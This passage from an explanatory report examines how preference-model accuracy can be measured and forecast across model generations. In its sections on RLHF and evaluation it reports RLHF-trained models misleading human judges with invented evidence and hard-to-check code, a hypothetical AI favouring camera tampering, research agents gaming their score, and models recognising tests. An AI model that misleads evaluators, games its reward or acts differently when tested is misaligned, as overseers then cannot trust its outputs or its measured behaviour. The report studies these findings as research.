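A ten-point gain in true accuracy adds eight points to the score on easy pairs but only two on hard ones. With 1,000 hard pairs, the standard error of a single score is about 1.6 points, so a developer could easily miss the gain. If the developer tested the old model on easy pairs and the new model on hard ones, true accuracy could rise from 80% to 90% while the score fell from 74% to 58%.

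Asking more people helps if they make different mistakes. When each annotator is right 60% of the time, a majority vote of five is right 68% of the time, and a majority vote of 25 is right about 85% of the time. But if most people fall for the same confident-sounding error, a majority vote won't correct it.

Mistakes that many people share are also predictable. A model that had learned which answers fool people could score well above 60% on the hard pairs while favouring the worse answer in many of them. The model that best predicts people's choices may therefore not be the one that best judges quality.

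Keeping an old test avoids the drop in label quality, but the test then provides little information about new answers. According to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), early preference datasets mostly used simple prompts because models were less capable then. Two later datasets, UltraFeedback and Nectar, replaced human annotators with GPT-4, so a high score on their labels shows agreement with GPT-4, not necessarily with people.

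### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

An accuracy of 60% is realistic for people judging difficult answers under time pressure. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that people were about this accurate on a reading task, and less accurate after the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two preference models, one that had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments and one that had learned from Chatbot Arena votes. In the programming task, the model wrote Python programs and earned a reward when a program passed its two simplest tests. This reward imitated how people check code.

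The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes per question, and the students had ten minutes and could run the programs. Both groups judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which, and earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and source of reward | People's error rate, before → after | Wrong answers that people accepted, before → after |
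|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved of the trained models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. In the first row, people judged the answers less accurately than a coin flip would have, so a model that always knew the right answer would have agreed with them only 41.5% of the time.

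The trained reading model invented more believable evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently. The untrained one sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but often passed the tests people wrote for it. In one case, its program passed 27% of the official tests, compared with 58% for the untrained model's program. Yet it passed every test the evaluator tried, while the untrained model's program failed the evaluator's first test.

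People spent at least as long on the trained models' answers, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. Models trained on true correctness instead of imitated human judgement misled people far less often, which suggests the flawed reward was the cause.

The time limits were strict, however. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read, so the readers had to rely heavily on the model's argument. The models were also small and dated from 2023. The results may not apply to people with more time or better tools, but they are relevant to ordinary preference data, because untrained volunteers often spend about a minute on a comparison, as Wen and colleagues note. When a preference model gets better at predicting such judgements, part of the improvement may be in predicting which answers mislead people.

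### Choices don't show which of them are mistakes

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a more general argument in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines an AI with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do in every situation. This AI can predict the person perfectly, but it still has to work out what the person wants.

If the AI treats every choice as a sign of what the person wants, it will copy their mistakes. To do better than the person, it needs information about which choices were mistakes, which the table doesn't include. Training for accuracy won't supply it either, because a model scores the same for predicting a mistake as for predicting a good decision.

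For example, suppose someone chooses the more confident answer in 40% of hard pairs even though it is wrong. They may want correct answers but let confidence mislead them, or they may enjoy confident answers. Both explanations predict the same choices, so they have the same log loss, but they imply that an assistant should give different answers.

Developers usually assume that people make mistakes in some simple way, for example by choosing at random with a bias towards better options. The Bradley-Terry formula can be read this way. Christiano thinks such assumptions are badly wrong, because human decisions come from a messy mixture of processes and may have no clear goal. He thinks a good model of human error is about as hard to write down as a complete model of human behaviour.

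Like the similar argument in *Heroin model*, this one matters less for forecasting. Christiano expects ordinary progress in AI to produce systems that predict people fairly well, but he objects to treating a more accurate forecast of people's choices as better knowledge of what they want.

One good reply is Christiano's own concession that a simple model of error works in narrow areas where people act roughly rationally, such as driving from one place to another. Choosing the clearer of two recipes may be similar, but choosing between two plans for a city is not.

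Another reply is that researchers can gather evidence about mistakes by giving people more time. In the reading task, three to five people working without a time limit supplied the correct answers, so Wen and colleagues could tell when hurried readers were wrong. This doesn't fully answer Christiano, since his imaginary table already includes what people would say after more thought, and somebody must still decide that these later judgments count for more. That decision is easy for most comparisons of chatbot answers, but answers that people still can't assess after a week are a harder problem.

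The most ambitious reply is that a capable model may already contain a good representation of what people are trying to choose, in which case flawed labels would only need to train it to use that representation.

### Can a strong model see past a weak teacher's mistakes?

At OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this idea with a weak model in place of the human. They trained a small model, the teacher, on correct labels and had it label new examples. A larger model, the student, then learned from the teacher's imperfect labels. For comparison, they also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels, which gave them a ceiling. They measured success by the share of the gap that the student recovered:

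gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 65%, the student 66% and the ceiling 75%, the student has recovered 10% of the gap.

The results were much worse for preferences than for other tasks. On 22 language tasks, on subjects such as ethics and common sense, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On the comparisons used to train ChatGPT's preference models, students usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%, even when the teacher was not much smaller. Random errors in the test labels wouldn't explain the low recovery, because they shrink both differences in the formula by the same factor. Burns and colleagues left the cause open.

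Students recovered another 10 to 20 percentage points of the gap if they first learned to write text like the answers in the comparisons. Also stopping the training at the ideal moment brought the total to about 30 to 40% of the gap, but finding that moment required correct labels.

One result supports the ambitious reply to Christiano. Larger students copied their teachers' mistakes less often than smaller ones, although the training rewarded copying. But Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold when the teacher is human. The students in their experiments hadn't learned from text full of small models' mistakes, whereas future models will have learned from a great deal of text containing human mistakes. Skill at modelling people might make this problem worse, because a model that predicts people very well could easily copy their errors.

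*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an extreme example in which an AI predicts what cameras will show and searches for plans whose predicted outcomes look good to people. Some of those plans involve tampering with the cameras. The AI may have information about the tampering, but people who judge only the pictures would prefer such a plan, and a model trained on their judgements could learn to rank it higher too.

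### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Later experiments show that 10% is not a fixed limit. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, repeated the basic method with open models on public preference data. Their Llama models had 1 and 8 billion parameters, and their Qwen models 1.7 and 8 billion. The table gives their results for helpfulness, with the gap between teacher and ceiling worked out from the published figures:

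| Dataset | Llama: gap in points | Llama: gap recovered | Qwen: gap in points | Qwen: gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 5.3 | 32% | 3.5 | −88% |
| Anthropic's helpfulness data | 3.2 | 99% | 0.3 | 173% |
| UltraFeedback | 2.4 | 73% | 0.5 | −89% |

A negative figure means the student did worse than its teacher. The extreme Qwen results on the last two datasets mean little, because the gap was half a point or less, so a tiny change in accuracy changes the ratio greatly. Such small gaps are another sign that size alone adds little to accuracy on some preference data.

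Le and colleagues found that the students fell an average of 6.4 points short of the ceiling on other preference datasets, compared with 1.0 point on the original. Weak labels accounted for only about 1.2 of the 6.4 points. Most of the shortfall came from the change of dataset.

The largest reported improvement came from AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent a week tuning known methods on chat preferences and recovered at most 23% of the gap between two small Qwen models. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for a combined 800 hours and recovered 97%.

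One of the agents' methods, which recovered 78%, bears quite directly on Christiano's argument because it learns a model of the teacher's errors. It estimates how likely the teacher is to be wrong about each pair, using clues such as the teacher's confidence and whether the stronger model agrees, and corrects the labels accordingly. But when the researchers tried it on helpfulness data with Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, which could be chance.

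The 97% figure also warrants some caution, because the agents could submit as many attempts for scoring as they liked. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the agents' methods may depend on features of particular models and datasets, and that the agents sometimes tried to game the score. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it found.

All these experiments rely on trusted labels to show whether the student has surpassed its teacher. Researchers would have no such labels for answers that nobody can judge, so they couldn't calculate the share of the gap recovered.

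### Doing without human labels

Another approach is to leave out the teacher. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), Wen, Ankner and colleagues used a model with no post-training to label the comparisons. Their method searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each one from all the others. It also rules out contradictions, such as A being better than B and B being better than A. They then train the model on these labels.

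On comparisons of chatbot answers, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way matched the majority view of four people 68.0% of the time. The same model trained on labels from individual crowd workers matched it 65.5% of the time. With 933 test pairs, the difference isn't conclusive, but the method did at least as well without any human labels. When the task was to guess which of two blog posts a man had written, people were right 60% of the time and the model about 80%.

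The method fails when the preference is unusual. The researchers built a test in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and the model did no better than guessing because it couldn't know about this taste without being told. The method finds an idea of "better" that the model already has, and people still have to check that it is the one they meant. It may therefore help with judging difficult answers when people broadly want the same thing, but it can't replace information about an individual's tastes.

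### Skill that a test does not show

The same study shows that a model can have a skill that prompting doesn't reveal. Before this training, the models often did no better than chance at comparing chatbot answers, even with a carefully written prompt. A researcher who tested them only by prompting would have concluded that they couldn't do the task.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it studied distinguish internally between test prompts and ordinary ones. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) warns that such recognition could make a test overestimate or underestimate the property it is meant to measure. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic document reporting that an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because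 the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

But recognising a test doesn't necessarily change the result. The same paper cites research in which reasoning models wrote that they were being tested but behaved much as before. This concern is also mostly about safety tests, and there is less reason to expect a model to hide its skill at choosing the better of two chatbot answers. When a test of preference judgement understates a model's skill, a poor prompt is probably the more common cause.

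### Which of the three claims is at risk?

Hidden skill mainly makes it harder to tell whether an ability persists from one model generation to the next. A successor can seem to have lost an ability when it only needs a different prompt or a little training. Hidden skill also makes forecasts less reliable, because a better method of drawing it out can raise scores suddenly without a new model.

Mistaken labels mainly cast doubt on claims of improvement. A flat score may hide real progress, and a rising score may mean the model is better at reproducing people's errors. Christiano's argument makes the second possibility hard to rule out, because accuracy at predicting people's choices can't distinguish it from a better understanding of what they want. If the three claims are only about predicting choices, his argument doesn't weaken any of them.

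Scores become harder to predict because a forecaster has to predict the annotators' accuracy as well as the model's. If hard pairs grow from 20% to 60% of a test, and annotators are right as often as in the first example, the score of a model that always knows the better answer falls from 84% to 72%. A forecaster who extrapolated from earlier scores would miss that fall unless they also knew how quickly the answers were becoming harder to judge.

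## How can a forecast for the next generation be made and tested?

Researchers have often tried to predict how well a large model will do a task by testing smaller or earlier models. Most of the tasks, such as arithmetic or science questions, had right answers, so the results are only indirect evidence about preference modelling, but they do show where forecasts tend to go wrong.

### Jumps that depend on the metric

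Some skills seem to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size. Researchers call these emergent abilities, and nobody could forecast them by extending the scores of smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of the reported jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a model must get five digits right to solve a sum, and has the same independent chance p of getting each one right. Its chance of solving the whole sum is p⁵:

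| Each digit right | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sum right | 8% | 17% | 33% | 59% | 77% |

The model's accuracy on individual digits improves steadily, but its accuracy on whole sums barely rises at first and then climbs sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues counted the errors in GPT-3's sums instead of marking each sum right or wrong, the improvement became smooth. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, over 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under just two scoring rules. One requires an exact match with the answer, and the other gives credit only if the model rates the right option as the most probable.

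Small tests make this worse. A model that solves one sum in 1,000 has an 82% chance of scoring zero on a test of 200 sums, which would make it look unable to add.

Accuracy counts a preference pair as correct only when the model gives the preferred answer a probability above 50%, so it can jump if many pairs cross that threshold at about the same model size. This is more likely when the pairs resemble each other, for example when people preferred the shorter answer in all of them. It is less likely in a varied test, because different pairs cross the threshold at different model sizes. A forecaster should therefore track log loss, which has no threshold, as well as accuracy.

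Some jumps remain even with a better metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that on two knowledge tests, models began to improve only after their loss on ordinary text fell below a certain point, even when the researchers scored the probability of the right answer. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models trained to add numbers fell into two clusters, one better than the other, although they differed only in their random starting points, so a forecast of the average would describe few of them well. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains only some of the reported jumps. It probably doesn't explain WorldPM's sudden improvement after 12.6 million pairs, because that improvement appeared in the loss itself.

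### Trends that change direction

A smooth trend can also reverse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest in which people submitted tasks on which larger models did worse. The organisers received 99 submissions and gave prizes to 11. In one winning task, the model had to repeat a sentence exactly, including its spelling mistakes. Small models usually copied the mistakes, while larger ones more often corrected them.

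Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, then tried the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. Performance still fell steadily with size on only four tasks. On six it fell and then recovered, and on one it rose throughout. Extending the contest's downward trends to the largest PaLM model would therefore have given the wrong direction on seven of the 11 tasks.

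Wei and colleagues speculate that these tasks contain an easier "distractor" task. On this account, small models can do neither task, medium-sized ones do the distractor instead of the real task, and large ones learn to ignore the distractor. However, the largest model often scored no better than the smallest. Something similar could happen with preferences, where choosing the longer answer is an obvious distractor. WorldPM's models learned that shortcut early and relied on it less as they grew.

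Performance can also improve with model size and then get worse, as it did on a contest task about ignoring instructions hidden in a text. When Wei and colleagues added one solved example to the prompt, none of the four remaining tasks still showed a steady decline.

### How often single-task forecasts work

The contest looked for unusual tasks, so it can't show how common such trends are. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 established tasks from an earlier study that had linked accuracy to a model's loss on ordinary text. Only 18 (39%) followed a smooth, predictable curve. On the others, accuracy fell, changed direction, jumped, scattered widely or showed no trend.

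Even a curve that fits well in one study may not hold in another. Lourie and colleagues compared two sets of experiments that shared ten tasks. On a test of common sense, accuracy rose smoothly in one set and changed direction in the other, perhaps because the two sets offered different numbers of answer choices. Some irregularity probably comes from weak experiments. One set showed no trend on a reading test only because its models were too similar in loss.

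Forecasting seems to be much easier when the models have learned from the same data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes research in which, under that condition, loss on ordinary text corresponded closely to performance on tasks, even across different architectures. But developers usually change the data between generations, so a forecaster can't count on that condition.

Some recent methods do better:

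- *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicted the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times the training compute of those used for the fit. The average error was below 3 percentage points.
- *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a network to predict a model's later accuracy from its earlier accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. On 66 tasks its average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for a conventional curve.
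- *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) deals with tasks on which small models score zero. It gives the models hints of varying strength, fits one formula to all the results, and uses it to predict how larger models will do without hints.

A forecast error of 2 or 3 points is small on a test where each generation gains ten points, but large for preference modelling. In Norman and colleagues' comparison of judges, the main OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models gained 2 points or less on MT-Bench, so a forecast of no change would have been at least as accurate as one with that error.

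Few studies fit a trend to one period's models and test it on the next period's. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this with thousands of open models in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. For each level of training compute, they estimated a score that 98% of models should not exceed, then checked what share of the next period's models stayed below it. That share was within 2 percentage points of 98% on four of six tests. On hard mathematics, newer models exceeded the old limit more often than expected.

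The 2-point figure is weak evidence of accuracy, because a limit set absurdly high would hold for 100% of models and still be only 2 points off. On a stricter measure, which also penalises a limit for being too high, the curve based on compute still did better than a fixed limit that ignored compute, but its error was only about a fifth lower. The main tests also only covered forecasts three months ahead, within the range of compute already observed, and none of them tested preferences.

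### Using many benchmarks to predict one skill

A developer may not disclose how much compute it used, and different developers get different results from the same amount. Observational scaling laws avoid these problems by using benchmark scores in place of compute. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, developed the method with 77 open models from 21 families.

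They first collected each model's scores on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. These scores tend to rise and fall together, so a few numbers can summarise them. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sums of the scores that capture the most variation between models. The first sum, roughly a measure of general ability, captured nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together about 97%. The second mainly reflected reasoning and the third programming.

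They then fitted an S-shaped curve from these three numbers to accuracy on the target task:

accuracy ≈ σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the model's three summary scores, the β weights measure how much each score matters for the task, and α is the intercept. Within a model family, the summary scores rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, but families differ in how much ability they get from the same amount of compute.

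Ruan and colleagues usually fitted the curve to weaker models and tested it on stronger ones. The curve accurately predicted several skills that others had called emergent, and was much more accurate than a curve based on compute. It also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent (a model that carries out tasks over many steps) from weaker models, although this test used only one or two held-out models per benchmark.

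They also published their formulas in May 2024, before some of the test models existed. By September they had tested the formulas on 20 new models, including one with 405 billion parameters, and the predictions held up well. This is a much stronger test than fitting a curve to old results. But the formulas used the new models' own benchmark scores, so they predicted one test result from others. Forecasting a model's result before its release would also require forecasting those benchmark scores, which adds another source of error.

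The method works for preferences only if general ability is closely linked to performance on the preference task. Ziems and colleagues used the first summary score in this way and found a fairly close link for opinions in Canada and almost none for those in Myanmar.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known single score of this kind is Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced its method, which combines benchmarks of different difficulty so that old and new models can be placed on one scale. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the index estimates the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together, just as some school examinations estimate pupils' abilities and questions' difficulties. Its scale is set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The benchmarks cover programming, mathematics, agent tasks, knowledge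 and writing, but not predicting people's choices.

The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. In September 2026, Epoch listed GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest flagship, at 167. If the trend continues, the best model a year later will score about 181.

This forecast could easily fail. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth sped up by about 90% in April 2024, so extending the earlier trend would have predicted only about half the growth that followed. Individual scores are uncertain too. The 90% interval for o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, is 145.3 to 148.5, which overlaps with Gemini 2.5 Pro's interval of 142.6 to 147.3.

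Scores also change between editions of the index. An earlier Epoch table lists GPT-4 at 125.8, while Globaia, an outside dashboard that uses Epoch's data, lists it at 122 and the current best score at 174. A forecaster should save one edition and take every value from it.

For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that converts an ECI value into an expected score. A forecaster could fit one for a preference test, but it might be almost flat. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 2.0 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on MT-Bench. Gemini 2.5 Pro has an ECI of 144.6 and Gemini 3 Pro has 154.0, so if Gemini 3.1 Pro is at least as capable as Gemini 3 Pro, its ECI is at least 9 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. At that rate, a year's rise of 14 ECI points would add at most about 3 points on MT-Bench. Two models are far too few for a real forecast, but at this rate even a large error in the ECI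 forecast would change the predicted MT-Bench score very little.

Some skills follow ECI quite well. In *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), models predict events in simulated worlds taken from a strategy game, and their success on the shortest-term forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.63 with ECI. But *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) found on the same benchmark that the sign of the relationship can depend on the scoring rule. On long-term forecasts, models with a higher ECI did better on yes-or-no questions (a correlation of 0.45) but worse when they had to give a range of possible values (−0.42). The more capable models predicted that rapid growth would continue, so their upper estimates were much too high when growth stopped.

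Merrill and colleagues found the same pattern with measles, house prices and inflation, though not with influenza or with series that grew in a straight line. Their study doesn't cover preferences, but it is a good reason to score a predictor of public opinion on its whole distribution of answers as well as on whether it picks the majority.

### A test in eight steps

A fair test for preferences could go as follows, where N is the current generation and N+1 the next:

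1. Fix the items, prompts and scoring rules before N+1 comes out.
2. Collect fresh judgements from at least five people per item.
3. Estimate the agreement ceiling for each type of preference.
4. Fit a trend to the scores of all generations up to N.
5. Publish a dated forecast for N+1, with an interval.
6. When N+1 comes out, compare the forecast's error with the errors of two simple guesses, "no change" and "same gain as last time".
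7. Report the results separately for each type of preference.
8. Repeat the test for several generations.

The items should be private, because N+1 may otherwise have learned them in training. A second set, collected after N+1's training has ended, would show whether the first set leaked, provided that N can still be tested on it. A new model may also need a different prompt, so testers can try the same number of prompts on each model to find a good one, using practice items that don't count towards the score.

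Five judgements per item give a range for the ceiling. Predicting each person's choice from the majority of the other four underestimates the ceiling, and using the majority of all five overestimates it. If people split 70/30 on every item, the two methods would give about 61% and 75%, while the true ceiling is 70%.

The ceiling changes the forecast. Suppose generation N−1 scored 66% and N scored 70%. A straight line gives 74% for N+1 and 78% for N+2. If the ceiling is 78%, a more sensible curve levels off between 50% (guessing) and 78%:

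accuracy = 0.50 + 0.28 · σ(a + b · generation)

Fitting this to the same two scores gives 73.1% for N+1 and 75.1% for N+2. The two forecasts differ by less than one percentage point for N+1 and by almost three for N+2.

The prediction interval has to allow for changes in the training recipe as well as chance variation in test results, and it is wide when there are few past generations to learn from. Suppose accuracy rose by 1, 2 and 3 points over the last three generations, and that gains roughly follow a bell curve. The forecast is a further gain of 2 points, but the 90% interval runs from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 5.4, so the forecaster can't rule out a decline even after three gains in a row.

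The two simple guesses show whether a forecast adds anything. This table applies them to Norman and colleagues' scores, using GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to predict GPT-5.4, and the mini versions to predict GPT-5.4-mini:

| Model and test | Actual score | Error of "no change" | Error of "same gain as last time" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, MT-Bench | 83.6% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.4, JudgeBench | 81.2% | 6.1 | 2.3 |
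| GPT-5.4, RewardBench | 94.0% | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, MT-Bench | 78.8% | 4.3 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, JudgeBench | 69.6% | 4.2 | 10.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, RewardBench | 90.1% | 0.2 | 6.6 |

"No change" was closer than "same gain as last time" in four of the six cases, including both on MT-Bench, the test that mainly measures preference. Its average error was 3.1 points, compared with 4.6. The small model might have done better with its reasoning switched on, so these six cases don't show which guess is better in general. But beating only "same gain as last time" is weak evidence of forecasting skill.

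### How many pairs the test needs

Suppose the true accuracy rises from 70% to 72%, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the gain with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. If each model judges its own random sample of pairs, the number of pairs per model is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, and 7.85 comes from the chosen detection rate and risk of a false alarm. This gives 7.85 × 0.4116 / 0.0004, or about 8,000 pairs per model and 16,000 altogether.

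It is much cheaper to show both models the same pairs. If both get a pair right or both get it wrong, that pair contributes nothing to the difference, so hard and easy pairs no longer add noise. Suppose the new model corrects its predecessor's error on 6% of pairs (g) and makes a new error on 4% (l). Then

n = 7.85 × [g + l − (g − l)²] / (g − l)²

which is 7.85 × 0.0996 / 0.0004, or about 2,000 pairs in total. With five people judging each pair, the researchers need about 10,000 judgements instead of 80,000.

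The reduction in pairs depends on how similar the models are. If they differ on 20% of pairs (11% gained and 9% lost), the test needs about 3,900 pairs. Detecting a gain of only half a point, which Bai and colleagues' formula gives for doubling a model's size, would take about 31,000 pairs even if the models differed on only 10%. These numbers assume that the pairs are independent. Several pairs built from the same question would provide less information than the same number of independent pairs.

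### A confirmed gain with 80 losses

With 2,000 pairs, the expected result is 120 gains and 80 losses. The new model is then 2 percentage points more accurate, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 3.4, so the test confirms improvement. However, the new model gets 80 pairs wrong that the older model got right, which is 4% of all pairs and 5.7% of the 1,400 that the older model got right.

Losses on this scale aren't unusual. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found that larger models did worse than smaller ones on 3.9% to 11.3% of problems, depending on the benchmark. Picking out problems after seeing the scores will always include some that fit this pattern only by chance, so the true shares may be lower.

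Some of the 80 losses may also be due to chance. Models can give different answers when asked the same question twice, so the researchers should run the old model a second time. If the second run loses 3% of the pairs, most of the new model's 4% could be noise.

A loss also means little when people are evenly divided. Five judgements aren't enough to rule this out, because at least four of them will agree 37.5% of the time even when the population is split 50/50. The researchers could ask new people to judge the lost pairs, and should do the same for the gained pairs so that they don't discount only the new model's errors.

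Losses matter most when they are concentrated in one subject. Suppose the test contains 100 pairs about medical advice and the old model got 75 right. If the new model gets 30 of those wrong and gets two of the other 25 right, its accuracy on medical advice drops from 75% to 47%, even though its overall accuracy rises by 2 points.

A drop that large is easy to see, but with 200 pairs of one type and models that differ on 10% of them, a decline of less than about 6 points will often go undetected. Testing many types also makes false alarms more likely. With ten types and a 5% risk of a false alarm for each, the chance of at least one is 40%. The researchers should therefore decide in advance which types matter most and collect more pairs for those.

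### What would refute each claim

Each claim needs its own standard, set before the new model comes out. The plan should include a minimum accuracy for persistence and specify whether that minimum applies to the average, to each type of preference, or to both.

| Claim | Result that would refute it | Result that would leave it open |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Accuracy is clearly below the chosen minimum, even after a fair search for a prompt | The interval for accuracy includes the minimum |
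| Improvement | The new model is clearly worse than the old one on the same pairs | The interval for the gain includes zero |
| Predictability | Over several generations, the forecasts do no better than the simple guesses, or their intervals miss far too often | One forecast misses |

The claim that a skill persists on every item is stricter, because a single real loss would refute it. Hardly any new model could pass. A gain can also be real but too small to matter, as when the plan sets 1 point as the smallest useful gain and the interval runs from 0.1 to 0.6.

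Predictability takes longest to test. A good 90% interval misses one time in ten, so a single miss proves little. Two or more misses in five forecasts would happen by chance 8% of the time, but three or more would happen less than 1% of the time. The interval's width also matters, because one from 50% to 100% would almost never miss.

If a forecasting method were only as good as predicting "no change", it would still beat that prediction five times in a row about 3% of the time. OpenAI's three main models in the table came out about 11 months apart, so testing five forecasts in a row for one developer would take over four years at that pace. Testing forecasts for several developers at once would be faster, but their models often improve for the same reasons, so five forecasts made in the same year are weaker evidence than five made one after another.
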